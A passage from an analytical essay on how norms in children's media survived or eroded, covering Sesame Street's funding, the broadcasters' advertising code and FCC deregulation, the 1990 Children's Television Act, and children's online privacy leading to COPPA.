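In 1990 that came to 35 minutes a week for each network. The National Association of Broadcasters, whose advertising code the opening section described, objected that the figure for 1980 was wrong. Even if the true figure was only half of Rushnell's, the networks still cut their educational hours by more than two thirds in ten years. The association also objected, fairly, that local stations showed many educational programs that did not come from the networks. Its survey found slightly more than two hours of educational programs a week on the average commercial station in 1990. But the survey relied on stations' own descriptions of what was educational, and the FCC had found stations claiming programs that plainly weren't educational.

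The high figures of the 1970s show that advertising alone doesn't rule out educational programs. They also show the effect of outside pressure, since the FCC issued a policy statement in 1974 urging stations to serve children better. The FCC relaxed its expectations during the 1980s, as cable channels were taking viewers from the networks. Either change could explain much of the fall, and their effects can't be separated using the yearly totals.

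A network could also keep making a program that many children could no longer watch. In January 1982 Peggy Charren, the head of the campaign group Action for Children's Television, told the FCC about a long-running CBS show for young children, evidently *Captain Kangaroo*. CBS still made the show, but stations in 26 of the country's 50 largest markets had dropped it, and viewers in Phoenix could see it only at 5:30 in the morning (Education Week, 1982). CBS had run an advertisement suggesting that children get up a little earlier. Someone who checked only the network's program list would have thought the norm was intact.

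In Kidscreen (1997), a program director at a small Fox station called Nickelodeon a bigger threat to children's ratings than the FCC's new requirements for educational shows, which did not apply to cable channels. An executive at another station acknowledged that educational shows generally drew lower ratings, but cited the cartoon *Captain Planet* as evidence that a show could be both educational and popular.

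The split did give many children more to watch. The Television Academy's history credits Nickelodeon, the Disney channel and other cable networks with extensive experiments in children's drama, puppetry and news magazines, while the old networks relied mostly on cartoons. But families had to pay for cable, and the FCC calculated in 1996 that 37 percent of children aged two to eleven lived in homes without it. Those homes were poorer on average, and free educational programs were likely to matter most there.

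### The rules behind *Sesame Street*

*Sesame Street* first aired on noncommercial stations on November 10, 1969. It grew out of a dinner-party conversation between Joan Ganz Cooney, a producer of documentaries for public television, and Lloyd Morrisett, an executive at the Carnegie Corporation, a philanthropic foundation. They wanted to find out whether television could prepare preschool children for school, especially poor children in big cities. Federal agencies and foundations paid for it. The start-up and first season cost about $8 million, according to Buckingham's *Sesame Street 50 years on*.

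Cooney and Morrisett set up the Children's Television Workshop, now Sesame Workshop, to make the show, and it adopted several rules that commercial producers did not follow. Academics and the creative staff worked out a written curriculum together in seminars led by Gerald Lesser, a Harvard professor. A research department under Edward Palmer tested formats and segments on children to see whether they paid attention and understood. The program carried no advertisements but borrowed their style. Its makers cut it into short, quick pieces because children were used to commercial breaks, and put lessons where the advertisements would have been. The workshop also hired an outside body, the Educational Testing Service, to measure what viewers had learned.

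Each of these rules would have cost an advertising-funded network money without bringing any in. They helped the workshop raise money, because its funders were paying for learning and the workshop could offer them evidence of it. John White of National Educational Television, an earlier public network, thought the seminars were meant to head off criticism. Together with the early research, he said, they gave the show "the Good Housekeeping seal of approval before it hit the air". He may well be right, but that doesn't make the rules worthless, because a producer whose budget depends on showing that children learn has a strong reason to find out whether they do.

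The same dependence gave the workshop a reason to defend favorable results. Critics disputed both whether children learned from the show and whether it had narrowed the gap between disadvantaged and better-off children. The proposals that won the first grants had promised particular help for disadvantaged children. A later re-analysis of the Educational Testing Service's data, led by the psychologist Thomas Cook, fed a bitter argument about the gap, and Lesser and Palmer responded forcefully to the critics.

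Buckingham doubts that a national program open to everyone, like *Sesame Street*, could ever have closed the learning gap between poorer and better-off children. If all children watch and all learn the same amount, the gap stays the same, and if better-off children watch more, it widens. Studies cited in the FCC's 1995 notice provide better evidence that children who watched *Sesame Street* learned the concepts and skills it taught.

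Cooney's strongest argument to funders was about cost. In a December 1970 report to Carnegie, she compared the show's cost with that of Head Start, the federal preschool program for poor children. Buckingham gives the figures in *Going forward*.

| | Initial budget | Children reached | Cost per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sesame Street* | $8 million | about 7 million | about $1.14 |
| Head Start (1967) | $127 million | fewer than 500,000 | more than $254 |

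Even if a Sesame Street viewer gained only one two-hundredth as much as a Head Start pupil, the show would still achieve more per dollar. But a low cost per child isn't evidence of learning, and watching a program is very different from attending preschool. Edward Zigler, who directed Head Start, worried that the show would become a "band-aid" that let the government avoid larger reforms. Head Start was among the first of the show's original funders to withdraw.

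### From grants to merchandise and streaming

The workshop could not expect grants on that scale to continue, and during the 1970s it turned to selling merchandise and licensing the program abroad. It expanded its merchandising in the 1980s and 1990s, and Buckingham thinks it sometimes went too far, as with theme parks and electronic games. Corporate sponsorship of the show began in 1998. New episodes appeared first on free television for 45 years, but in 2015 the workshop sold the first showing to HBO, a subscription channel. Four years later it announced a similar arrangement with the streaming service HBO Max, which also became the only place to stream the old episodes. Public stations still received new episodes nine months after their first showing.

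Netflix took over streaming of new Sesame Street episodes in 2025, under a deal that let public stations show them on the same day. Some of the norms set in 1969 have therefore lasted much better than others.

| Norm in 1969 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| A written curriculum, and tests with children | Kept |
| No advertisements | Kept between the segments, with corporate sponsors from 1998 and a large trade in toys |
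| New episodes free to every child at once | Given up in 2015, restored in 2025 |
| Special attention to poor children in cities | Faded by the late 1970s |

Sesame Workshop has kept its curriculum and testing through every change of funder, and it has a commercial reason to do so. Parents buy an alphabet book with Elmo on the cover partly because they trust the people behind it. Employing a few researchers costs little compared with the value of that trust, which competitors can't easily copy.

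The ban on advertisements is a harder case. A child watching the show sees no commercial breaks, but the characters are used to sell toys in shopping malls. This differs somewhat from what Birch did in the invented market of drawing apps, where toy makers paid to put their characters on the screen. The workshop invented its characters to teach, and the toys came later. But once a puppet brings in a large part of the budget, the producers have a reason to give it more screen time, whether or not it teaches better than the others. Buckingham notes that the show's educational reputation limits this, since parents who welcome a book may object to some of the toys.

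The HBO deal drew the loudest protests, and critics accused the workshop of abandoning the poor families it had promised to serve. The delay probably did only modest harm, since a three-year-old learning the alphabet gains little from seeing an episode in January rather than in October. The loss of free streaming for the old episodes may have mattered more. But Buckingham's account of the workshop's newsletters for parents suggests that its attention had moved away from poor families decades earlier. By the early 1980s, as the grants shrank and the show had to appeal to everyone, the newsletters read like a magazine for middle-class parents, with interviews with pediatricians and childcare experts.

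That early change attracted much less notice than the HBO deal, perhaps because no contract recorded it and no child lost access to anything. It weakened the program's aim without changing any rule that an outsider could check.

### Parents as customers

Parents pay for toys, subscriptions and cable. The historian Paul Ringel regards this as normal, and the public money behind *Sesame Street* as a brief exception in nearly two centuries of private production for American children. Because parents have usually been the buyers, they have had considerable influence over what their children read and watch.

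Two American magazines show how much parents' money can protect a children's publication from commercial pressure. *Jack and Jill* (founded in 1938) and *Highlights for Children* (1946) were both aimed at parents who wanted wholesome and educational reading for their children, and neither carried ordinary advertising in the 1950s. Then *Jack and Jill* replaced its editor with two younger ones, who brought in cartoon characters and television stars, and in 1962 it began accepting outside advertisements. *Highlights* never did, apart from occasional notices for book clubs and encyclopedias. Buckingham, who read through issues of *Jack and Jill* from the period, says sales of such magazines may have been only in the tens of thousands in the 1950s and have since passed two million.

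The commercial publisher of *Highlights* kept a limit on advertising in the magazine for more than seventy years while its market grew. Histories of broken promises leave out cases like this. It helps that parents can check the limit by turning the pages. But *Jack and Jill* had the same kind of customers and the same visible promise, and gave it up. Because parents paid for both magazines, both could afford to limit advertising, but their owners and editors decided whether to keep the limit. When *Jack and Jill* did take advertising, it did so cautiously, probably because its publisher feared losing the parents who bought it.

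Children's media funded by parents benefits only the children whose parents pay. A magazine without advertisements costs more than some families will spend, and a subscription channel also leaves out some children until cable or streaming reaches every home.

### The United Kingdom

British households with a television pay a license fee that funds the BBC, so it does not depend on advertisers or foundations. According to Education Week (1984), the BBC broadcast 840 hours of children's television a year for viewing at home, an eighth of its schedule, and 630 of those hours were new. PBS, the American public network, showed about 150 new hours, mostly for preschoolers, in a country with four times the population. None of the three American commercial networks had a regular daily informational program for children.

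The BBC had secure funding but adopted different rules from the workshop. The head of its children's department, Monica Sims, refused to buy *Sesame Street* and circulated a paper explaining why. The workshop accused Sims of "falsehoods and fabrications" and obtained a substantial retraction. Both organizations were free of advertisers and took children seriously, but they disagreed about what made a good program. Public money makes it possible to keep a strict norm but does not determine what that norm is.

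British commercial channels made children's programs for decades too, because their licenses required it. The Communications Act 2003 loosened those requirements, and the channels then cut their original children's programs heavily, while the BBC continued to make its own. Later in the decade the regulator, Ofcom, restricted junk-food advertising around children's programs, which removed some of the revenue that had paid for them.

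The contrast fits the view that funding decides whether norms survive, but commercial channels had also been legally required to provide new children's programs. That requirement lost most of its force when Parliament loosened it. If the channels had been following a norm of their own, they would have had less reason to cut so much. Digital children's channels and the advertising limits both made the programs more expensive in the same few years, so nobody can say with confidence how much of the decline each caused.

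The limits on junk-food advertising also show how one protection can make another harder to fund. Children saw fewer advertisements for sweets and burgers, but commercial channels had one more reason not to make programs for them. American broadcasters had warned of this in the early 1970s, when campaigners asked the FCC to ban all commercials from children's programs. The warning was self-serving, but the problem was real, because a program that loses revenue to a rule needs another source of money to continue.

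### Two objections to public funding

Public funding can keep a norm in force, but for a shrinking share of children. A public broadcaster, like Alder in the invented market, may follow its rules perfectly while most of children's viewing moves to other services such as YouTube.

The founders of *Sesame Street* had hoped to avoid this by showing that a carefully tested program could attract millions of children, so that commercial networks might make their own. Twenty years later, Walsh found that educational programs were still left almost entirely to public television, and a children's programmer at ABC was as frank as Laybourne about the reasons. The *Sesame Street* approach had been popular with viewers for two decades, but commercial rivals still had little reason to pay for it, so the norm was confined to a protected part of the market.

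A protected part of the market can still be large. The first season had about 7 million viewers by Cooney's figures, more than any preschool system could have reached at the time. Public money also need not stay with the channel that first received it, because a producer can take its program to whichever services children use. The deals with HBO and Netflix did roughly this, although they gave those companies a say in who could watch and when.

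The other objection is that a broadcaster freed from advertisers becomes dependent on politicians. Television Academy's *Public Television* describes American public broadcasting's arrangements as "perpetually precarious". Congress set up the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 to pass federal money to stations. For decades Congress approved this money two years ahead so that a quarrel over one program could not lead to an immediate cut. But advance approval did not stop a determined majority from voting in July 2025 to take back money already approved, and the corporation began to close down.

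Market pressure and political pressure work at different speeds. A station that depends on advertising may lose a few viewers each year and trim its educational programs a little each time, as the American networks did. A legislature may leave a public broadcaster's budget alone for decades and then eliminate it. If the chance of that is 3 percent in any year, it is about 46 percent over twenty years. Someone reviewing the broadcaster's record in the nineteenth year would probably see an unbroken norm and conclude that it was safe.

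Dependence on public money can also change a broadcaster's behavior long before any cut. Frequent talk of cuts encouraged PBS to pursue licensing deals and, in 2009, to begin using Nielsen ratings, the audience counts that advertisers rely on. A broadcaster that studies the same ratings as its commercial rivals will feel some of their temptation to favor whatever draws the largest audience.

Advertising is still not a safer source of funding for a norm that costs money every year. Over one decade, the American networks dropped most of their educational hours, while public stations continued to show *Sesame Street* every weekday. But the show owes much of its survival to having more than one source of income. When federal agencies withdrew, the workshop had income from toys and foreign sales, and when those fell short, it had a subscription channel. Each new source brought its own pressure,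 and under the 2015 subscription deal, poorer children had to wait for new episodes. Many small public stations have no comparable income, and federal money was often the largest single part of their budgets.

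## Broadcasters' advertising code and what followed its end

Commercial stations gave up many educational programs, but for several years they kept another norm that cost them money, a limit on advertising in children's programs. By January 1976 most of them had agreed to show no more than 9½ minutes of advertising and other interruptions per hour of weekend children's programs, down from 16 a few years earlier. They agreed to this through the television code of the National Association of Broadcasters, so the code is a good test of whether an industry can keep a norm by policing itself.

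### How the code worked

Any commercial station could subscribe to the code, even if it did not belong to the association. In 1978 more than 65 percent subscribed, and they accounted for about 85 percent of viewing, according to *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (Greene, 1982), a ruling in the antitrust suit that ended the code. Among network affiliates in the fifty largest markets, over 93 percent subscribed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1979).

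The code capped "non-program material", which meant commercials, a station's promotions for its own shows and any unusually long credits. A network affiliate could show up to 9½ minutes of it an hour in the evening, when audiences were largest, and up to 16 minutes an hour during most other hours. Children's programs eventually had lower daytime limits.

The code's staff had an annual budget of about $770,000. They checked samples of stations' program logs, covering one or two five-day periods a year. The association could suspend a station for serious violations after a formal hearing, and a suspended station lost the right to display the code's seal. This penalty was light because the association could not take away a station's license. But one code official told the FCC that stations disliked being known as "someone bucking what appears to be a good system". Some advertisers also preferred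 stations that subscribed to the code.

A shared cap may also have cost stations less than it seems, because when every station sells fewer minutes, advertisers bid more for those that remain. For example, a station that sells 12 minutes an hour at $1,000 each and must cut to 9½ loses no revenue if the price rises to about $1,263 a minute. A station that made the same cut alone could not expect such a rise, because advertisers would go to its rivals. The association's lawyer conceded that the code affected prices, but only in the sense that "everything has an impact on price".

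### Cuts under threat of regulation

In February 1970, Action for Children's Television (ACT), Peggy Charren's campaign group, asked the FCC to ban all commercials from children's programs, rather than just cap them, and to stop performers from mentioning brands. It also wanted every station to show 14 hours of children's programs a week, divided among three age groups. The FCC received more than 100,000 comments, according to the appeals court ruling in *Action for Children's Television v. Federal Communications Commission* (Tamm, 1977). The public strongly supported ACT's aims, but most broadcasters and advertisers opposed them.

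While the FCC considered the petition, the association reduced its own limits. In 1972 it voted to cut the limit from 16 minutes to 12, apparently only for weekend programs. In June 1974, after its officials had met privately with FCC chairman Richard Wiley, it agreed to lower the limits in two steps to 9½ minutes on weekends and 12 on weekdays. It also banned commercials for vitamins and drugs during children's programs and restricted selling by a program's host.

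ACT complained in court that Wiley had coerced the industry behind closed doors and shut out the public. Tamm thought it might have been "impolitic" not to invite comments on the association's proposals, but found nothing unlawful. ACT's complaint was about procedure, but it is also a reason not to give the industry much credit for the cuts. The industry made them during four years when the FCC might have banned the advertising altogether.

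In its October 1974 policy, the FCC refused to ban advertising, because advertising paid for the programs, and adopted the association's new limits as its benchmark. It then changed the license renewal form so that stations had to report how much they advertised to children. It also asked stations to make a "meaningful effort" on programming by showing a reasonable amount of educational material, serving preschool and school-age children separately, and scheduling some programs on weekdays. The FCC did not set a minimum number of hours, because it was wary of supervising what broadcasters said.

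### What the 1979 task force found

Stations had until January 1976 to comply with the whole policy. In 1978 the FCC revived its Children's Television Task Force to check whether they had. The staff reported in the fall of 1979 that broadcasters had generally followed the guidelines on advertising but not those on programs. The FCC's notice in the Federal Register (1980) gives the staff's figures for the average station, comparing the season before the policy with one after the deadline.

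| Hours of children's programs a week | 1973–74 | 1977–78 |
|---|---|---|
| All programs, all stations | 10.5 | 11.3 |
| All programs, network affiliates | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| All programs, independent stations | 10.6 | 14.3 |
| Educational programs from the networks | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| Educational programs from other distributors | 1.42 | 1.14 |

All of the growth came from independent stations, and none of it was in educational programs. Few stations had increased their efforts to serve particular age groups. Nearly half of children's programs still ran on weekends, when children did only 8 percent of their viewing.

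The comparison is unusually clean because the same regulator made both requests of the same stations, in the same document and with the same deadline. One likely reason for the difference is that a station can tell when it has broken a numerical limit. A manager who schedules eleven minutes of commercials in an hour on Saturday morning knows that this is over the limit of 9½, and so does anyone who reads the log. Nobody can say at what point an effort stops being "meaningful", so a station could interpret the word in its own favor without lying, and the FCC would have found it hard to refuse a license on that basis. The task force found that the renewal form did not collect enough information about children's programs to measure what stations had done.

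The task force's explanation was mainly financial. A cap on advertising lets a station keep its popular cartoon, and a higher price per minute may make up part of the lost revenue. An educational program for preschoolers, however, replaces the cartoon and draws fewer viewers. The 1979 finding therefore can't separate the effect of vague wording from the effect of cost, but it does show that asking stations for a reasonable amount of unprofitable programming had almost no effect in four years.

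The staff recommended that each station show five hours a week of educational programs for preschoolers and 2½ hours for older children, on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. The FCC invited comments on this and other options but did not adopt the staff's proposal. In January 1982 three children's television groups urged it to adopt guidelines. Education Week reported that Charren told the commissioners that many of the children they had first been concerned about were already having children of their own.

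### The Federal Trade Commission's attempt

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive advertising, had tried to agree on guidelines with the industry in the early 1970s. EBSCO's *FTC Conducts Hearings on Ads Aimed at Children* reports that broadcasters rejected a series of proposals and the talks ended in 1974.

In 1978 the FTC's staff instead proposed a rule that would have banned television advertising to children too young to understand what advertising is for, and advertising of the most sugary foods to somewhat older children. Broadcasters, advertisers and food companies fought the proposal, and the *Washington Post* accused the agency of wanting to be a "national nanny". In 1980 Congress barred the FTC from restricting children's advertising on the ground that it was unfair, and the agency closed the proceeding the next year. The broadcasters' association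 had cut its limits when a ban seemed possible, and after 1980 it had much less reason to fear one.

### The antitrust case

Another part of the government objected that the code limited advertising too much. In June 1979, a few months before the task force reported, the Justice Department sued the association under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against agreements that restrain competition. It argued that stations were conspiring to sell less advertising time and that this kept prices up. The suit challenged the caps on minutes, the limits on how often commercials could interrupt a program, and a rule against advertising two unrelated products in one commercial shorter than 60 seconds.

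No court ruled that the limits on advertising to children were illegal. On March 3, 1982, Judge Harold Greene struck down only the rule on advertising two products in one commercial, which forced a company to buy a full minute even if it wanted only half of one. He ruled that the caps on advertising minutes needed a trial, because the code itself might have had little effect on supply or price when an hour has only sixty minutes and the FCC already discouraged excessive advertising.

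The association settled in July, so there was no trial. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982), entered on November 23, required it to cancel all the challenged rules, including the limits of 9½ and 12 minutes for children's programs, and barred it from adopting new ones for ten years. The suit did not affect the rest of the code, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982). The association could have kept its ban on vitamin commercials, for example, but it gave up the entire code.

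ACT had asked the court to keep the limits on children's advertising. In *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters* (1982), the judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia was sympathetic but refused, because Congress had already decided that competition came first and a court could not make an exception for a good cause. He noted that each station could still limit its own advertising and that the FCC appeared to have the power to set limits for all of them. The first option was of little use, because a station acting alone would give up advertising minutes without getting a higher price for the rest. The code had solved that problem, and an FCC rule would have solved it too.

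### Deregulation

The FCC instead loosened its rules under Mark Fowler, its chairman since 1981, who wanted to leave as much of television as possible to the market. In January 1984 the commission stopped asking broadcasters for educational programs and programs for particular ages, and kept only a general duty to consider children's needs. Later that year it abolished its numerical guidelines on advertising. It expected viewers to abandon any station that showed too many commercials.

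The second order did not mention children. Even the broadcasters' association asked the FCC to clarify what had happened to the children's limits. In 1986 the commission confirmed that they were gone and gave its reasons in two sentences. Starr (1987), in *Action for Children's Television v. F.C.C.*, sent the decision back for a better explanation because the FCC had not answered the arguments that first led it to protect children. In 1974 the FCC had cited evidence that very young children can't tell a commercial from a program, which makes them unlikely to change channels to avoid advertising.

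When the researchers Dale Kunkel and Walter Gantz sampled children's television in 1990, the networks were showing about ten minutes of commercials an hour and cable channels about seven. The networks' commercials alone took up slightly more time than the old weekend limit had allowed for commercials and promotions together. The standard had eroded, but much less than ACT had feared. These figures give some support to the Justice Department's prediction that competition for viewers would hold advertising down. But by 1990 Congress was close to passing a law on children's advertising, which also gave stations a reason to limit commercials.

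### Toy-based programs

Counts of commercials leave out programs that are themselves promotions. In 1969 the FCC objected to *Hot Wheels*, an ABC cartoon that shared its name with a line of toy cars, and told stations to log part of it as advertising. In September 1983 *He-Man and the Masters of the Universe*, a series about another line of toys, began airing on stations across the country. *The Transformers* and *G.I. Joe* followed, and by the late 1980s there were dozens of such series.

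*He-Man* began before either of the 1984 orders, so they didn't start the trend. The code had already ended when the show began, and toy companies could see that Fowler's FCC was unlikely to repeat the *Hot Wheels* decision. The 1984 orders removed most of the remaining risk.

A cap on advertising minutes would not have stopped these programs, because a half-hour story about a toy uses none. Birch, the fictional maker of drawing apps, got around its rule against advertising in much the same way. The task force correctly expected more stations to bring more children's programs. But it also warned that there was no guarantee of educational ones, and many of the new programs promoted toys.

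### The 1990 limits compared with the code

Congress passed a bill to restore the limits in 1988, but President Reagan did not sign it and it did not become law. *F.C.C. Adopts Final Rule on Children's Television* (Walsh, 1991) reported that the Children's Television Act of 1990 became law even though President Bush also refused to sign it. The Act can be compared directly with the code.

| | Code, from January 1975 | Code, from January 1976 | 1990 Act |
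|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend limit, minutes an hour | 10 | 9½ | 10½ |
| Weekday limit, minutes an hour | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Promotions for the station's own children's programs | Counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Who had to comply | Subscribing stations | Subscribing stations | All commercial stations, cable and satellite |

The law allows one more minute an hour at weekends than the code did. The weekday limits are the same number of minutes, but the law's is looser because it doesn't count a station's promotions for its own programs. A station that showed 11 minutes of commercials and two minutes of promotions for its own cartoons in a weekday hour would have broken the code but would comply with the law.

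In exchange, the law covers everyone, including the stations outside the code, which had accounted for about 15 percent of viewing, and cable channels, which had had no such limits. The penalty is also heavier than the loss of a seal. *Children's Television Act of 1990* (1992) explains that the FCC must consider a station's compliance when it renews the license. But enforcement has been uneven. GAO's *Children's Television Act* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the FCC relied on broadcasters to report their own violations and had no comparable oversight of cable and satellite companies.

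Toy-based series remained legal. Under the FCC's 1991 rules, a program about a toy counted as advertising only if commercials for the same toy ran during it.

### From an open-ended duty to three hours a week

As in 1974, the 1990 Act set a numerical limit on advertising but no minimum for educational programs. It required stations to serve children's "educational and informational needs". According to a 2018 FCC notice, the agency defined this to include any program that furthered a child's positive development "in any respect", and declined to require a set number of hours.

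Stations again interpreted the duty in their own favor. Some counted general news and game shows toward it. One station listed *The Jetsons*, a cartoon about a family in the future, as a lesson about life in the twenty-first century. In 1995 the FCC considered three surveys from the early 1990s that put the average between 3.4 and 4.6 hours a week. It trusted none of them because they too relied on stations' own descriptions. Kunkel, who conducted the survey with the lowest figure, also thought that figure was probably inflated.

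In 1996 the FCC finally set a guideline of three hours a week for programs that had education as a significant purpose. If a station met it, the FCC's staff could approve that part of its license renewal. The programs had to run regularly, between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., and last at least half an hour.

Stations generally met the guideline. This is stronger evidence for countable rules than the 1979 finding, because stations now showed educational programs even though these were still unprofitable. The number was probably not the only reason they complied, though. By 1996 the FCC had the backing of an act of Congress and was more willing to enforce it.

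A station can also meet a numerical requirement with the least possible effort. In its review of the years 1997 to 1999, the FCC found that stations in the West displaced 16 percent of these children's programs, mostly for sports, compared with 6 percent in the East. A game that starts at noon in New York starts at 9 a.m. in Los Angeles, in the middle of the children's schedule.

In July 2019 the FCC relaxed the rules. The main changes, as Shields (2019) described them shortly before the vote, let stations begin their educational programs at 6 a.m. and move some of them to secondary digital channels that fewer people watch. CBS, Fox and NBC had lobbied for looser rules. Children were now less likely to come across the programs, but a count of hours would not show this weakening because the required total stayed at about three hours a week.

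### Cable, video and public television as substitutes

The FCC reasoned in 1984, and in much the same way in 2019, that children could find good programs elsewhere. The strongest form of this argument is that children need a supply of educational programs, whether or not every station contributes. A cable channel that specializes in children's programs may provide them better than a reluctant broadcaster with a quota. In *Action for Children's Television v. F.C.C.* (1985), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the FCC could judge the video market as a whole and that compulsory programs raised serious legal problems.

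The task force had found some evidence for this view. In 1979, cable companies already offered three packages of children's programs, one of them a full-time channel, with more educational content than commercial broadcasters provided. The staff thought the most promising long-term solution was more channels and programs that viewers paid for directly.

They recommended a rule for the short run because they knew that most families did not have these services. The FCC warned in the Federal Register that cable and subscription television did not reach every community and that many public stations had weak signals. Only four years later, it abandoned its request for educational programs. In 1996, more than a third of young children still had no cable at home. The market eventually produced what the deregulators had expected, but many children grew up before it reached them.

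Their case was stronger by 2019, when children could watch an enormous number of programs online. It still depended partly on public television, which is free to every family but relies on money the FCC does not control. Congress took back the federal funding for public broadcasting in 2025. Butts (June 2026) reported in *Congress Proposes Zero Funding for Local Public Broadcasters' Educational Programming* on a proposal to give no money to Ready to Learn, the federal program that supports educational television for young children. Public broadcasters hoped Congress would restore the money.

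## Children's privacy on the early web and the move to law

Children's websites went from their first industry guidelines to a federal law in 21 months, from January 1997 to October 1998, and very few sites followed the guidelines in the meantime. The broadcasters' advertising code, by contrast, lasted thirty years and covered most of American television.

### How children's sites collected data

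By one estimate, almost a million children were using the web in early 1996, and companies that sold cereal, toys and films were building sites for them. *Web of Deception*, a report from the advocacy group Center for Media Education (CME), described these sites (Montgomery and Pasnik, 1996). KidsCom, a site for children aged 4 to 15, required children to give their name, age, sex and e-mail address before they could enter. They could then answer more questions to earn KidsKash, a play currency that bought prizes. The site for the film *Batman Forever* asked children to help Commissioner Gordon with a census of Gotham City, which included a question about how likely they were to buy the film on video.

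Some sites then wrote to the child. When CME registered on the Kellogg's site as a five-year-old, it received an e-mail about Valentine cards, signed "Love, Snap! Crackle! Pop!", after the three cartoon elves who advertise the company's cereal. Television commercials also used such characters, but they could not write to individual children.

Montgomery and Pasnik wanted regulation and chose examples that supported it. But in a much larger survey two years later, FTC staff found similar practices, including imaginary characters who asked children for information.

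### The industry's guidelines

Two trade bodies wrote rules for children's data in 1997, starting with the Direct Marketing Association in January. It urged marketers to let parents opt out and to encourage young children to ask their parents' permission. It did not ask companies to notify parents directly or get their consent, even before passing a child's details to another company.

The Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), part of the Council of Better Business Bureaus, issued stricter guidelines in April. Advertisers had to make "reasonable efforts" to notify parents and give them a choice. They needed a parent's consent before collecting information that would let someone contact the child offline, or that the site would post publicly or share with other companies. For less sensitive data, such as an e-mail address for the company's own use, notice and a chance to opt out were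 enough.

CARU also had a way to enforce its rules. In its June 1998 report to Congress, *Privacy Online*, the FTC credited CARU with a "remarkably high level of compliance" in older media over many years, but said it had not achieved the same online.

### KidsCom and GeoCities

On May 13, 1996, CME asked the FTC to act against KidsCom, complaining that the site did not disclose its purpose to children. Children answered questions to earn prizes, and SpectraCom, the company behind the site, used some of the answers for market research. One section presented new products as if KidsCom had chosen them independently, but according to CME, manufacturers had to donate goods worth at least $1,000 to appear there.

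The FTC's staff replied fourteen months later that KidsCom had probably broken the general law against unfair and deceptive practices (FTC, 1997). They considered it deceptive to collect a child's details for one stated purpose and also use them for another that would matter to parents, without clearly telling the parents. They thought it was probably unfair to give a child's identifying details to anyone else without notifying parents and letting them control the disclosure. KidsCom's pen-pal service had done this by showing a child's first name, age, e-mail address and interests to other registered users, who could have included adults posing as children.

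The staff did not recommend a penalty. KidsCom had begun e-mailing parents, and it now required a signed form by fax or mail before it released a child's details to pen pals. It also marked advertisements with a cartoon bug. The staff found no evidence that KidsCom had released identifying details for marketing. Since many other sites collected data from children, the staff also wanted to tell the whole industry how they read the law. KidsCom had strengthened its protections as the market grew, but only after someone complained.

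The FTC brought its first internet privacy case in 1998, against GeoCities, a very popular site where people could make their own home pages. In its Senate testimony, *Protection of Children's Privacy on the World Wide Web* (1998), the FTC said it had accused GeoCities of misleading its members, who included thousands of children. GeoCities had allegedly given members' registration details to other companies, which sent them offers they had not agreed to receive. To settle the case, GeoCities agreed to post a clear privacy notice and to get a parent's consent before collecting identifying information from children aged 12 and under.

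The FTC could pursue a company that misled people about their data, but it generally could not make a company adopt a privacy policy. Because a site with no policy could not violate one, the law gave firms a reason to avoid written commitments, especially ones they were unsure of keeping.

### Two counts of children's sites

In June 1997 the Center for Media Education (CME) and the Consumer Federation of America examined 38 sites from lists of popular places for children, concentrating on large companies that marketed to children. Their *Public Workshop on Consumer Information Privacy Supplemental Comments for the Record* (1997) reports that 90 percent of the sites collected identifying information from children. None first obtained verifiable parental consent, meaning consent that the site has some way of checking. One in five told children to check with their parents, 40 percent offered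 incentives such as free merchandise or sweepstakes, and a quarter e-mailed the child after the first visit.

The FTC carried out a larger count in March 1998. Its staff visited 1,402 commercial sites, including 212 aimed mainly at children aged 15 or younger. They drew the children's sites from Yahooligans!, Yahoo's directory for children.

| What the children's sites did | Share of the 212 sites |
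|---|---|
| Collected personal information from children | 89% |
| Made any statement about their use of information | 54% |
| Told children to ask a parent first | 23% |
| Said parents could have data deleted or stop its use | 8% |
| Said they would notify parents | 7% |
| Required a parent's consent first | 1% (three sites) |

The 54 percent figure is generous because staff counted almost any statement. One of their examples was "We reserve the right to do whatever we want with the information we collect".

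Neither sample was random. The advocates looked for big marketers, and the FTC had announced that it would use the Yahooligans! directory, so site operators had time to improve their pages. But the share of sites collecting data was nearly the same in both samples, so the choice of sites probably doesn't explain the result. Both counts relied mostly on what a visitor could see, so a site that contacted parents without mentioning it would have looked worse than it was.

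### Whether a norm had eroded

The written norm of asking for parental consent never took hold among sites, so it could not have eroded. Eleven months after CARU published its guidelines, only three of the FTC's 212 sites required consent, and neither count contains any sign that more than a handful of sites ever asked for it.

The answer is different if the norm was the older, broader one that a company should deal with a young child only through a parent. The FTC told the Senate that this was still ordinary practice offline. On that view, the norm did not carry over to the web, and it covered less of children's lives as they spent more time there. The number of American children aged 12 and under online rose from 3.5 million in 1997 to more than 6 million in 1998. But the norm may not have been very strong offline. Montgomery and Pasnik repeat a campaign group's claim that one marketing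 company, Metromail, added information on 67,000 children to its database every week.

Eleven months was also a short trial. After the FTC's report, an official of the Direct Marketing Association still said that "self-regulation is the only thing that will work", according to Government Technology's *To Regulate or Not to Regulate*. The FTC left adults' privacy to the industry, which gives some idea of what more time would have achieved. It warned that it would favor new government powers if it did not see progress by the end of 1998. Landesberg and Mazzarella (1999) report in *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* that 93 percent of the hundred busiest sites had some statement about privacy, up from 71 percent of a similar group a year earlier. But only 22 percent addressed all four protections the FTC wanted: notice, choice, access to one's own data, and security.

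The threat of a law had led companies to post privacy notices quickly, but they were slower to add fuller protection. A company can write a notice in an afternoon. Waiting for a parent's signed form loses it registrations, because a child who has to find a parent and a fax machine may go to a site that requires neither.

### How COPPA works

President Clinton signed COPPA on October 21, 1998, four months after the FTC recommended a law. The FTC had also proposed lighter protection for teenagers, with parental notice and a chance to opt out, but Congress limited the law to children under 13.

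The law applies to commercial sites directed to children and to any other site with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting data from a child under 13. These operators must post a privacy policy, notify parents, and get their verifiable consent before collecting, using or disclosing a child's information. Parents can see the data, have it deleted and stop further collection. Sites must also keep the data secure, and they can't require a child to give more information than is reasonably necessary for an activity.

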